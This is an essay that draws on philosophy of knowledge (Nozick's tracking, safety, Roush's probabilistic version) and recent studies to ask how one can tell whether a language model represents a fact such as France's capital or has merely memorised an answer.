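# How to tell whether a model represents a fact or has memorised an answer

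## What it means to represent a fact, and what it means to memorise an answer

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Given "The capital of France is", nearly any language model continues with "Paris". The model may represent the fact in a form it can use to answer many questions, or it may have memorised "Paris" as the reply to that familiar wording. Telling these apart is a problem in both machine learning and the philosophy of knowledge, and researchers have several kinds of test for it.

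Two systems can both complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" but store different things. One is a table of strings in which a row pairs that sentence opening with "Paris", and the system prints the second string whenever it receives the first. The other stores a single item linking France to Paris and uses it to answer many questions, such as which city houses the French parliament, which country has its government in Paris, and where a foreign ambassador to France will probably live. (It needs some further assumptions for these, such as that parliaments sit in capitals, which is false of the Netherlands.) If we replace Paris with Lyon in both systems, the table changes only its reply to that one sentence, while the other system also changes its answers about the parliament and the ambassador to Lyon.

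### Inside a model

A real language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, with no visible rows or items. Training determines the values of these weights. The model receives text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Post-training then refines the model, often to reduce false statements. Finetuning is any further training of a trained model, usually on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

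The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. The activations, which are the numbers the model computes on its way from an input to its next-word probabilities, change from one input to the next. For "The capital of France is", the model might give "Paris" a probability of 90% and spread the rest over words such as "a", "located" and "Lyon". A program picks a word from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

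So whatever the model has retained about France must be stored in the weights, and it must affect the activations when a question requires it. Whether it resembles a row or an item is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between facts.

### A fact that nobody could work out

The table and the other system both had to store something, so it would be a mistake to call the first memory and the second understanding. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) separates systematic facts, such as that 17 is less than 252,395, from arbitrary ones, which nobody could infer from the other facts in the training data. Birthdays are the standard example of arbitrary facts, with none of the learnable patterns that spelling has. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer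 only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model learning modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) first memorised sums, then found a general method, and later discarded the memorised sums. A model can't do the same for France's capital, because there is no general method to find. Capitals are a little less arbitrary than birthdays, since guessing the largest city gives the right answer for France, though it gives the wrong one, Sydney, for Australia.

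Both systems store information, but they differ in how widely they can use it. A *memorised answer* is a correct reply that is tied to particular wording or training text and does not carry over to other questions that depend on the same fact. A *representation of a fact* is an internal state that corresponds to the fact and helps produce the answers to many different questions about it.

These definitions leave open whether models know anything, which is useful because people disagree about it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% denied that language models currently know things and 11% affirmed it. Among the computer scientists, 31% denied it and 34% affirmed it.

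Cognitive science has a similar definition of representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, exploiting it enables behaviour that holds up under small changes of circumstance, and the state helps cause that behaviour. In Yetman's example, the information on a map of Toronto would not be exploitable if the map's owner could only use it to soak up spilled milk. A working map should also help with a trip between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

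A row in the table meets most of these conditions. It carries information about France's capital, the system can use that information, and the row causes the reply. It fails the robustness condition because it doesn't work for any wording that isn't in the table. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that if carrying information were enough for representation, memorising and representing would be compatible.

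A defender of the table could have it match each input to the most similar row, so that slightly reworded questions still get the same reply. Yetman answers that grouping inputs by similarity already requires stored representations of their features. That seems right, but those features might be about wording. For example, a system that groups questions by the letters they share represents spelling, and it could do so without any state that represents the fact about France.

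Many cases fall between representing a fact and memorising an answer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, give the example that Paris is the capital of France. The model has in one sense memorised this, because it is a specific piece of information, but the fact isn't tied to any particular sentence in the training text. They looked for this middle ground in the weights of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights. Their method ranks components of the weights by how sharply the model's prediction error, averaged over many texts, responds to changes in them. Components used across many texts therefore rank higher than those used for only a few.

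Merullo and colleagues removed low-ranking components in three layers and measured how much of each ability remained. Recitation of memorised passages fell to 3–16% of its earlier level, while answering factual questions from memory stayed at 74–86%, answering them with a source text in the prompt at 93–99%, and logical reasoning at 95–106%. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, but accuracy on companies' chief executives dropped by 78%. These results fit badly with a sharp division between recitation and all other abilities. However, they come from one family of fairly small models, and the edit shows which abilities rely on narrowly used weights, not whether a given answer depends on its wording.

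### Three senses of "memorised"

People use the word for at least three things, and a model can show one without the others.

In work on privacy and copyright, memorisation usually means word-for-word reproduction. Researchers give a model the opening of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues exactly as the original does. An exact match does not prove that the model is relying on memory. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* that a model that counts correctly from 1 to 1,000 may simply be following the pattern. They also imagine a German speaker and an English speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The English speaker relies more on memory, because the German speaker could have predicted many of the words. Some measures account for this predictability, such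 as counterfactual memorisation (how much better models do on an example when it was in their training data). When Ghosh and colleagues used such measures to rank three strings by how strongly they were memorised, the order was the reverse of the one given by a plain recitation measure.

A model can also fail by answering correctly only when the wording is familiar. In an example from Fierro and colleagues, a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one setting that resembles the training text, such as a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact only if it correctly answers all four test questions,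 two phrasings in each direction (for example, from France to Paris and from Paris to France).

The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 26–34%. The phrasing of the question had no significant effect, while rare facts and reversed questions accounted for many of the failures. The study used only two phrasings per question, but the result suggests that answers strictly tied to a question's wording may be uncommon in large models, at least for facts found in Wikipedia.

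A model can also store a fact without connecting it to related facts. It might name France's capital however the question is worded, yet fail to say which country has Paris as its capital. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that finetuning on "A is B" does not teach "B is A". But Calderon and colleagues found that their models handled reversed questions about as well as direct ones, or better, when they could choose the answer from a list. The models mostly fell behind only when they had to produce the answer themselves, so the connection apparently existed but was hard to use.

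Fierro and colleagues tried a strict standard for how a belief must connect to others. Under it, a model believes a claim only if it also accepts everything that follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, affirmed that platypuses are mammals and that platypuses lay eggs, but denied that mammals lay eggs. By the strict standard, it did not believe that platypuses are mammals. Many schoolchildren would fail too. Fierro and colleagues also offer a weaker definition, which requires only the relevant consequences, and only with high probability. This definition is more workable, and it makes isolation a matter of degree.

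### One correct answer

The table and the stored item both produce "Paris", so that answer is not evidence for one over the other. Yet many studies of factual knowledge in language models have counted a model as knowing a fact once it filled in one such blank correctly.

Asking more questions helps only so much, because a big enough table can hold any finite list of questions and answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that mimicked his aunt's conversation this way. A table fails only on questions it doesn't contain. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. When a model has been trained on much of the web, it is hard to be sure which questions it hasn't memorised answers to.

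Finding the answer in the training data also does little to show whether a model represents the fact or has memorised the answer. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied small models whose training text is public. In the larger of these, accuracy from memory was more than twice as high for answers that appeared in more than fifty documents as for answers that appeared in one to five. Frequent exposure could have produced this result by strengthening either a memorised string or a representation of the fact. A single wrong answer is similarly weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, since the models that Calderon and colleagues examined reproduced many facts in one setting and missed them in another.

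The difference matters for judging test scores. Questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for models, are widely available online, but *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) cautions that this does not prove models have memorised them. To test for memorisation, the paper rewords 100 of the questions while keeping the required knowledge the same. A model's score should fall only to the extent that it depended on familiar wording rather than knowledge of the subject.

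It also matters for predicting behaviour on new questions. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that contradicted what they had learned about world capitals, and recorded whether the answers followed memory or the prompt. Rephrasing the question alone could shift a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points, so someone who tested a model with one phrasing could have been badly wrong about its answers to another. Calderon and colleagues saw no effect of phrasing, perhaps because nothing in their prompts competed with memory.

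Reading what a model believes from its activations rather than its words makes sense only if some internal state represents the fact. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), about the company's own Claude models, describes a promising case. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, a model could answer "Austin" by repeating memorised text, without internally linking Dallas, Texas and Austin. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers found an intermediate step corresponding to Texas, and when they swapped it for California, the answer became "Sacramento". Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

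Since both systems give the same reply, telling them apart requires considering what would happen under different conditions. The philosopher Robert Nozick had already made this kind of comparison part of his definition of knowledge. Researchers change the question, such as by rewording or reversing it, and check whether the answers still agree. They change the training data, and compare models that saw a given text with models that did not. They read internal states by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether a statement is true. They also alter internal states, as in the Texas case, and check whether the answers change to match.

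## Tracking: when a belief would change if the fact changed

Nozick set out his definition of knowledge in the 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, part of which appeared again in abridged form as *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988). He wanted to say what a person needs, beyond a belief that happens to be true, in order to know something. On his account, a person S knows a claim p when four conditions hold:

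1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe it.
4. If p were true, even in slightly different circumstances, S would still believe it.

The usual names for the third and fourth conditions are *sensitivity* and *adherence*. A true belief that meets both *tracks* the truth.

Suppose Anna learned from an atlas that Paris is the capital of France, and Ben guessed it because Paris is the only French city he can name. Both are right, but only Anna's belief is sensitive to the fact. If the capital were Lyon, the atlas would have shown that and Anna would believe it was Lyon, while Ben would still have guessed Paris.

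### What the third and fourth conditions add

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998) gives the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that this is not enough, and Nozick gives a case of the kind Gettier had in mind. Two people are in my office. I have excellent evidence that the first owns a Ford, but he doesn't. The second, a stranger to me, does own one. My belief that someone in my office owns a Ford is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge because it isn't sensitive to the fact. If nobody in the office owned a Ford, my misleading evidence about the first person would still lead me to believe that somebody did.

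Nozick also considered requiring that the fact help to cause the belief. He rejected this partly because it fits mathematics poorly, and partly because of a counterexample. In it, scientists stimulate the brain of a man floating in a tank, which makes him believe that he is in a tank having his brain stimulated. The fact helps to cause his belief, but he still doesn't know it.

The third condition is about what would happen if p were false, not what happens in every imaginable situation where p is false. Philosophers often explain the difference with possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the less it differs from the actual world, the closer it is. "If I dropped this glass, it would break" is true because the glass breaks in the closest worlds where I drop it. Worlds where I drop it and someone has covered the floor with mattresses are further away,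 so they don't count. Nozick uses possible worlds as an aid without committing himself to any particular theory of them.

For Anna, the closest worlds where Paris is not the capital are presumably ones where the French government settled elsewhere and atlases reported it. Worlds where the government sits in Lyon but every atlas wrongly names Paris as the capital are much further away, so Anna's error there doesn't count against her.

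Whether someone knows a fact can depend on how close the misleading alternatives are, as in a case that Nozick takes from the philosopher Gail Stine, who credits it to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn in good light and believes it is a barn. Unknown to him, the region is full of papier-mâché copies that look just like barns from the road. If the object in the field were not a barn, it might well be one of the copies, and Henry would still take it for a barn, so he doesn't know that it is one. If the only copies were in another country, he might know, even though everything would look the same to him.

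The first two conditions require that p is true and that S believes it in the actual world. Adherence, the fourth condition, requires that S also believes p in nearby worlds where p is true. The man in the tank shows why Nozick wanted it. His belief that he is in a tank passes the third condition, because if he were not in the tank, nobody would be giving him that belief. But it fails the fourth, because the scientists could easily have made him believe he was at the beach while he was still in the tank.

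In another case, from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, newspapers correctly report a dictator's death in their first edition, and then all the country's media falsely deny it. One person happens to miss the denials and goes on believing the truth. If she had seen them, she would have changed her mind like everyone else, so her belief fails adherence too.

### Holding the method fixed

Nozick had to revise his conditions because of a case in which a grandmother sees her grandson running around outside and correctly believes that he is well. If he were ill, he would have stayed at home, and the family would have told her he was well to spare her the worry. She would still have believed he was well, so her belief fails the third condition. But surely she knows he is well, since she can see him running around.

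Nozick's solution was to keep her method of forming the belief the same across the worlds being compared. Under the revised third condition, if p were false and S used method M to decide whether p, S would not believe p by way of M. He changed the fourth condition in the same way. The grandmother's method is looking at her grandson. If he were ill and she looked at him, she would see that he was ill, so what the family might have said no longer matters.

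This solution requires a way of deciding what the method is, and Barrington (2020) points out in *Where Tracking Loses Traction* that Nozick gives no principled one. Suppose the method is looking at the grandson, and that if he were ill he would have sat reading. She would have thought him absorbed in his book, so she fails the third condition again. We could narrow the method to watching him play outside, but perhaps an ill grandson would have played lazily in the sandpit, and she would have thought him tired. If we narrow it further to watching him zip around, we consider only worlds where he zips around, even when he is ill. The method now contains all her evidence, so she could not see that he is ill, and no belief formed this way could be sensitive.

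We face a similar choice when describing a language model's method. If the method is "training on what people write about France", then in a world where the capital is Lyon, the training text would name Lyon and the model would probably answer Lyon too. If the method is "training on exactly these documents", the documents name Paris in every world, so the model would always answer Paris. Both descriptions fit the same training run, so whether the belief counts as sensitive depends on which one we choose.

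### Knowing something without knowing what follows from it

Most philosophers accept some form of *closure*, the principle that if you know one thing, and know that a second follows from it, you can come to know the second by deducing it from the first. Nozick's account violates this principle.

If Paris is the capital of France, then there is no conspiracy in which Lyon is the real capital and every atlas and website falsely lists Paris. Anna believes there is no such conspiracy, but she would believe this even if there were one, because the records would look exactly as they do now. On Nozick's account, therefore, she knows that Paris is the capital but doesn't know that there is no such conspiracy.

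Nozick accepted this result. It let him agree with sceptics that nobody knows they aren't in a tank, while denying that this stops anyone from knowing they are reading a book. Some readers find this acceptable, because the conspiracy and the tank are strange hypotheses and it is unclear how anyone could rule them out.

Saul Kripke's red barn case, from *Nozick on Knowledge* (2011), is more awkward because it is less exotic. Henry is again driving among fake barns, but this time nobody can make a red fake. He sees a real red barn. His belief that there is a red barn in the field is sensitive, because if it were false, he would be looking at a barn or a fake of some other colour, and he wouldn't believe it. He also believes that there is a barn in the field. If that were false, he might be looking at a white fake, and he would still think it was a barn. On the tracking account, then, Henry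 would know that there is a red barn in front of him without knowing that there is a barn.

A defender of Nozick can try to answer this objection by appealing to Henry's method. Suppose Henry reached both beliefs by seeing something that looked like a red barn. Only red barns look like red barns in this region, so by this method he would not believe there was a barn unless there was one, and both beliefs track the truth. This works only if Henry's method is "seeing what looks like a red barn" and not "looking at buildings from the road". As the grandmother case showed, it is hard to choose between such descriptions without being guided by the verdict we want.

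Fred Dretske, who developed an early tracking theory, explained failures of closure differently. On his view, to know something, a person has to rule out only the *relevant alternatives* to it. A zoo visitor can know that the animal in the pen is a zebra by ruling out lions and antelopes, without ruling out a mule that the keepers have painted with stripes. But to know that the animal is not a painted mule, she does have to rule that out, and she can't do so by looking at the stripes. She can therefore know that the animal is a zebra without knowing that it is not a painted mule, even though the second claim follows from the first.

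That explains why closure might fail, but it needs a rule for when an alternative is relevant. Nozick offered the rule that an alternative is relevant to p if it would or might be true if p were false. He added that anyone who adopts this rule has adopted his third condition in a longer form. I think he is right, so the theory of relevant alternatives is better seen as a defence of Nozick's verdicts than as a way to avoid them. It also doesn't help with the case of Henry's red barn, where the conclusion is hard to believe however we explain it.

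### Safety

Other philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson, replaced sensitivity with *safety*. A belief is safe if, in nearby situations where the subject believes p, p is true. Writing B for "S believes that p", and an arrow for "if the first were so, the second would be so", the two conditions are:

- Sensitivity: not-p → not-B
- Safety: B → p

Sensitivity and safety are different conditions because they are counterfactuals that start from different worlds. They look like the same statement turned round, and would be equivalent if they were ordinary "if–then" statements. To check sensitivity, we consider the nearest world where p is false, however distant it is, and look at what S believes there. To check safety, we look for false beliefs only in worlds close to the actual one.

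Anna's belief that there is no conspiracy about the French capital is insensitive but safe, because no such conspiracy exists in any world near ours. Safety also deals well with one of Barrington's objections to Nozick. Barrington is about as certain as anyone can be that Socrates was not thinking about the new PlayStation when he drank the hemlock. If Socrates had been thinking about it, Barrington would still believe that he wasn't, so Nozick has to deny that Barrington knows. But the worlds where Socrates was thinking about it are very far from ours, so the belief is safe.

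Barrington's case of Frank is less clear. An official authorises a nuclear strike that destroys the whole country where his friend Frank is staying, and he concludes that Frank is dead. In fact there is one obscure way to survive the blast, which involves tin foil, a headstand and a mouthful of tomato juice. The closest world where Frank is alive is one where he survives this way, because that is a much smaller change than cancelling the bomb, which would save everyone in the country. In that world the bomb still falls and the official still thinks Frank is dead, so his belief is insensitive, although he seems to know. Whether the belief is safe depends on whether the tin-foil world counts as nearby, which it might if a small change is enough to make a world near.

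Safety is also easier to satisfy for facts that could not easily have been different. If there are no nearby worlds where Paris isn't the capital of France, someone who would insist on Paris regardless of the evidence still holds a safe belief. A language model that would say "Paris" after any training at all would pass for the same reason. Safety is therefore a weak test of whether a belief responds to the fact, whatever its merits as a definition of knowledge.

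### True beliefs by the wrong route

The cases so far make tracking look too demanding. But in many of Barrington's 13 counterexamples, the belief tracks the truth and still does not seem to be knowledge.

In one case, a patient chooses a medical test despite overwhelming evidence against it. The test is extremely accurate, and the evidence is misleading because of an extraordinary series of coincidences. The patient believes the result, and he would have believed something different if his health had been different, so his belief tracks the fact. But he had every reason to distrust the test, so it seems wrong to say that he knows. Someone who thinks knowledge requires only a reliable connection to the world could say that he knows anyway. I find that hard to accept, though philosophers disagree about whether knowledge needs evidence that the knower can recognise as good.

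Two other cases depend on how the fact leads to the belief. In the first, I pass Jack Smith in the street and mistake him for his brother John, not knowing that Jack exists. I conclude that I have just seen a member of the Smith family. This is true, and I would not have believed it if no Smith had walked past. In the second, a tourist in Australia mixes up shark and dolphin fins, but the government has secretly cut the fins of both animals so that each looks like the other. The tourist sees a shark, applies his mistaken rule to the altered fin, and correctly concludes that it is a shark. The alteration cancels out his error, and would also do so in similar situations.

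A language model could be right in the same way. It might place Dallas in Oklahoma, treat Austin as the capital of Oklahoma, and so reach the correct answer, "Austin", through two wrong steps when asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Asking which state Dallas is in would expose the first mistake, but checking only the final answer would not.

In Barrington's last kind of case, the believer stays the same but his surroundings change. When the power goes out, a man inclined to believe in the supernatural concludes that a ghost has walked through the wall and broken the circuit. Suppose he is right. His belief still does not track the truth, because a fault in the grid could easily have caused the same outage. Now suppose that aliens, without his knowledge, protect his house from every cause of power failure except ghosts. His belief now tracks the truth, because only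 a ghost can cause an outage, but his reasons for it are no better than before.

Barrington concludes that a relation between a fact and a belief cannot by itself determine how good the believer's position is. In practice, the case implies that two language models with identical weights could differ in whether their answers track the truth, if one came from a process that follows the facts and the other from a process that would have produced "Paris" even if the fact were different. We could not tell which was which from the weights alone.

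### When p could not have been false

The third condition concerns what S would believe if p were false. That question has no answer if p could not have been false. For example, 17 × 24 = 408 is true in every possible world, so there is no closest world in which it is false. On the standard treatment of counterfactuals, a conditional with an impossible first part is automatically true, so everyone who believes that 17 × 24 = 408 passes the third condition, whether they multiplied it out, asked a friend or guessed.

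Nozick's account then has to rely on adherence, which excludes some lucky guesses. A person who picked 408 by rolling dice would have believed something else if the dice had fallen differently. But adherence is also satisfied by anyone who holds the answer firmly enough. A boy who cannot multiply, but whose father made him repeat "17 times 24 is 408" every morning, would believe it in all nearby circumstances.

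Safety has a similar problem. The belief that 17 × 24 = 408 can't be false in any situation, so it counts as safe however it was formed. Williamson and others avoid this by also considering neighbouring beliefs. The dice-roller could easily have believed that 17 × 24 = 418, which is false, so his method is not safe. The drilled boy would never have believed 418, but he could only guess at 18 × 24, and we have to decide whether that guess counts as coming from the same method.

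Arithmetic can't be changed, so one way to apply this to a language model is to change the numbers in the question. A stored reply to "17 × 24" alone would not let a model work out that 18 × 24 = 432. But this tests a general ability, so it doesn't show whether the model would still believe that 17 × 24 = 408 if that were false.

### Tracking as a pair of probabilities

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush rebuilt the account with probabilities in her book *Tracking Truth* (2005). In place of Nozick's third and fourth conditions, she requires that two conditional probabilities be high:

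- P(S believes p | p), the probability that S believes p, given that p is true
- P(S does not believe p | not-p), the probability that S does not believe p, given that p is false

The first corresponds to adherence and the second to sensitivity. Each has to pass a threshold close to 1. Someone who always says yes will score perfectly on adherence and zero on sensitivity.

An example with invented figures shows how this might work for language models. We run each of two training procedures 200 times. In 100 of each procedure's runs, the training text comes from a world where Paris is the capital of France, and in the other 100 it comes from worlds where another city is. After each run, we ask the model for the capital of France, and we count how often the answer is "Paris". For simplicity, we treat the model's answer as its belief.

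| | Says "Paris" when Paris is the capital | Says "Paris" when it is not | P(believes p \| p) | P(does not believe p \| not-p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | 96 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Procedure B | 96 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

In the actual world the two procedures are equally accurate, and no number of runs with Paris as the capital would separate them. They come apart only in the other 100 runs. If we set both thresholds at 0.95, A passes and B fails badly. (With 100 runs of each kind, A's result is not quite secure. The true rate behind 96 successes in 100 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.90 to 0.98.)

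We can also measure how strongly a model's answer supports the fact. A is 32 times as likely to answer "Paris" when Paris is the capital as when it is not (0.96 divided by 0.03). For B, the ratio is only about 1.07 (0.96 divided by 0.90), so its answer is almost no evidence that Paris is the capital.

The same figures show why safety is the easier standard. A rough probabilistic version of safety is P(p | S believes p), the chance that p is true given that S believes it. Unlike Roush's two probabilities, it depends on how likely p was to begin with:

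P(p | B) = P(B | p) × P(p) ÷ [P(B | p) × P(p) + P(B | not-p) × P(not-p)]

If Paris is the capital in half of the situations we consider, this gives 0.97 for A and 0.52 for B. If Paris is the capital in 99% of them, it gives more than 0.999 for A and 0.99 for B. B's score rises even though B is no more responsive to the facts, because it outputs "Paris" nearly every time and that answer is now nearly always correct.

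Roush's version can also disagree with Nozick's. Suppose A's three failures all come from worlds where France moved its capital only a month before the training text ends, so most of the text still names Paris as the capital. Of the worlds where p is false, these arguably differ least from ours. Nozick's third condition concerns those closest worlds, so by his test the belief is insensitive. By Roush's test, A still passes because it fails in only three runs out of 100. Her verdict seems better here, because we wouldn't normally fault a source for being a month out of date.

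Using probabilities also makes it less necessary to name a single method. Every way the grandmother might have formed her belief counts in proportion to its likelihood, so she tracks the fact less well the more likely her family is to deceive her. But someone has to supply the probabilities, and the figure of 0.97 for A depends on which alternatives to Paris the experimenter includes and how often. If half of the runs had used a recent move, A might have failed.

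The probabilities don't help directly with arithmetic either. A conditional probability given not-p has P(not-p) as its denominator. When p is 17 × 24 = 408, P(not-p) is zero, so the second condition is undefined. Roush treats knowledge of logical truths separately.

### Should models have to track the truth?

Work on what language models know has made little use of tracking in Nozick's sense. Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions a model could meet or fail. The definitions are true belief, justified true belief, knowledge as a basic state that cannot be broken down into belief plus something else, belief that comes from intellectual virtue, and knowledge as whatever supports accurate predictions. They cite Nozick for justified true belief, and in a note they present Gettier's cases as a challenge to him.

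Nozick does not himself present tracking as a form of justification. He has no separate condition about justification, and he introduces the third condition partly to deal with Gettier's cases, which appeared 18 years before his book. The label "justification" could fit in a looser sense, since Barrington describes externalists such as Nozick as explaining justification through things outside the subject's awareness. But a reader who took the label at face value would look for the model's reasons, and would not think to ask what the model would have said if the capital had been Lyon. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, also start from justified true belief, and ask whether some other form of knowledge might suit language models if justified true belief does not.

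Tracking is a useful standard for models because it doesn't rely on their explanations. A model can produce a fluent justification for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Tracking also explains why a single correct answer proves so little, and it replaces a vague question about knowledge with rates that an experimenter can estimate. It also reveals a fault that accuracy scores miss, as Procedure B shows.

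There are two reasons not to make tracking the only standard. It presupposes that the model has beliefs, which many of the people Fierro and colleagues surveyed may doubt, so it cannot settle their disagreement. It is also hard to apply to a finished model. Once training ends, nothing that happens in France affects the weights. If the government moved to Lyon tomorrow, the model would go on saying "Paris" until somebody retrained it or gave it newer text to read. The process that responds to the facts consists of people writing about France, someone collecting the text, and a training run using it.

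The most serious difficulty in using tracking to tell a represented fact from a memorised answer is that a memorised answer can track the truth too. Suppose someone used reliable text to compile the table of strings that pairs "The capital of France is" with "Paris". If the capital were Lyon, the text would have contained "Lyon", and so would the table. The table therefore passes the third condition, as Anna does. It may fail the fourth, adherence, if we count a slightly different wording of the question as a nearby circumstance, because it has no reply to that wording. This is a reason to take adherence seriously, but a larger table with many wordings would pass that condition too.

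To tell the table from a system that uses a single stored item, we have to change one fact in one place, leave the rest of the text or the model as it was, and see which other answers change. Imagining a world where France had always governed itself from Lyon does not separate the two. The text in that world would also have different sentences about the parliament and the ambassador, so a table compiled from it would answer questions about both correctly without connecting them.

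## What counts as a counterfactual world for a trained model

A trained model's weights are frozen, so it would still name Paris as the capital of France if the French government moved to Lyon tomorrow. The same is true of its answers about the president of Brazil, the population of Lagos and every other stored fact about the present. So none of these answers is sensitive to the facts in the literal sense.

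People also hold outdated beliefs, but the problem is milder for them. If France moved its capital while a scientist was spending the winter in Antarctica without news, she would go on believing that it was Paris. Nobody would conclude that she had never known the capital, and she would correct herself when she got home. A model does not correct itself in this way, and putting newer text in its prompt does not remove the old answer from its weights.

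One fix is to include a date in the fact. If p is "Paris was the capital of France when the training text was written", then p can only be false if something was different before training, and that difference could have affected the weights. The other fix is to keep the facts about France fixed and change something closer to the model.

### Four places to make the change

A counterfactual can change any of four stages leading from events in France to the model's answer: the events themselves (and the training texts as a result), the training texts alone, the prompt, or the model's internals.

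The choice of counterfactual world can determine whether we conclude that a model represents a fact or has memorised an answer. For example, the table of strings discussed earlier might have one row for "The capital of France is" and another for "The French parliament sits in".

| What changes | Reply about the capital | Reply about the parliament |
|---|---|---|
| France has always governed itself from Lyon, and people write accordingly | Lyon | Lyon |
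| Someone replaces "Paris" with "Lyon" in the training text, but only in sentences of the form "The capital of France is Paris" | Lyon | Paris |
| The prompt first asks the reader to suppose that Lyon is the capital | None, because no row matches | None |
| Someone overwrites the row about the capital | Lyon | Paris |

Only a change to one kind of sentence, or to one row, exposes the table.

Changing the texts alone can also mislead in the other direction. If the altered text calls Lyon the capital but still puts the parliament, the ministries and the embassies in Paris, a model that connects these facts has evidence for both cities and might reasonably keep answering "Paris".

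Changing the prompt tests a different ability, reasoning from a supposition. Someone who is sure that Paris is the capital can still work out where the president would probably live if the capital were Lyon. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) found something like this in models that are now several generations old. It measured how strongly each model preferred a real-world ending to a sentence, and how strongly it preferred the opposite ending once the prompt had stated a counterfactual. The two preferences were correlated in every model. Models set a fact aside more readily after a clear cue such as "if" when they had a better grasp of it. So a model may follow the supposition while holding the actual fact firmly, or ignore the supposition just because it is bad at suppositions. Fouilhé and colleagues rephrased questions about capitals and found that newer models don't follow prompts uniformly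 either.

### Tracking the texts and tracking the world

In a further case, France changes but the texts about it don't. If the government had moved to Lyon and every book, newspaper and website had kept naming Paris as the capital, a model trained on them would still answer "Paris", because those texts are its only access to France.

Most people are in much the same position about most capitals. Anna has only her atlas to rely on, and she would have believed it if it had listed a different city, but we still tend to say she knows the capital.

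*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* gives a way to defend this. It applies Nozick's condition to the reasons behind a belief instead of the belief itself, so a true belief is knowledge if it rests on reasons that would not have obtained if the belief were false. Unlike Nozick's account, this one keeps closure. If we treat the training text as the model's reasons, tracking the texts is enough as long as the texts track the fact.

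Invented figures can show how much a model's sensitivity to a fact depends on its training text. Suppose the model's answer follows the text 97% of the time, whether the text affirms or denies a claim. Suppose also that if Paris were not the capital, the text would reflect this 99% of the time. The probability that the model would not answer "Paris" in that case is 0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01, or about 0.96. If people tend to repeat a claim whether or not it is true, the text might reflect its falsity only 40% of the time. The probability that the model would not affirm the claim if it were false is then 0.97 × 0.40 + 0.03 × 0.60, or about 0.41, even though the model follows its text equally well in both cases.

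The case against models tracking the truth starts from how they are trained. A falsehood that people often write is as useful as a truth for predicting the next token. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes two views of language models that fit this. On one, a model simulates the many people who wrote its training text, and beliefs belong only to whichever writer it is imitating. On the other, it is a database, and the people who filled it are responsible for any contradictions. On either view, the model has no beliefs of its own that could track anything. By contrast, a person who hears that Lyon is the capital of France can ask who said so, notice that it conflicts with other things she has read, or go there and check.

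This contrast is less sharp than it used to be. Post-training pushes models towards truthful and consistent answers, and some researchers argue that this is enough for a model to have beliefs. Hase and colleagues also cite experiments in which models learned more during finetuning from sources that had proved informative. But they cite other work in which models relied on poor signs of trustworthiness when judging retrieved documents.

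A model whose answer tracks its training texts doesn't necessarily know the capital of France, because the texts might be wrong. Whether it represents the fact or has memorised an answer is a narrower question, about what training did with those texts. A model trained on uniformly false text about France could hold the false claim in a form just as widely usable as another model's true one. An experimenter asking the narrower question therefore loses little by changing the texts and not the actual capital.

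### If Lyon were the capital

Anyone rewriting the texts first has to decide what they would contain. "Suppose Lyon were the capital of France" doesn't specify when or why Lyon became the capital, and the right changes depend on both.

| Actual sentence | Paris never became the capital | The government moved to Lyon in 1990 | A law names Lyon the capital, but the government stays in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
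| The capital of France is Paris | False | False since 1990 | False |
| The president lives in the Élysée Palace in Paris | False, if the palace exists at all | Probably false since 1990 | True |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | Doubtful | True | True |
| "Paris has condemned the attack", meaning the government | Would name Lyon | Would name Lyon since 1990 | Probably unchanged |

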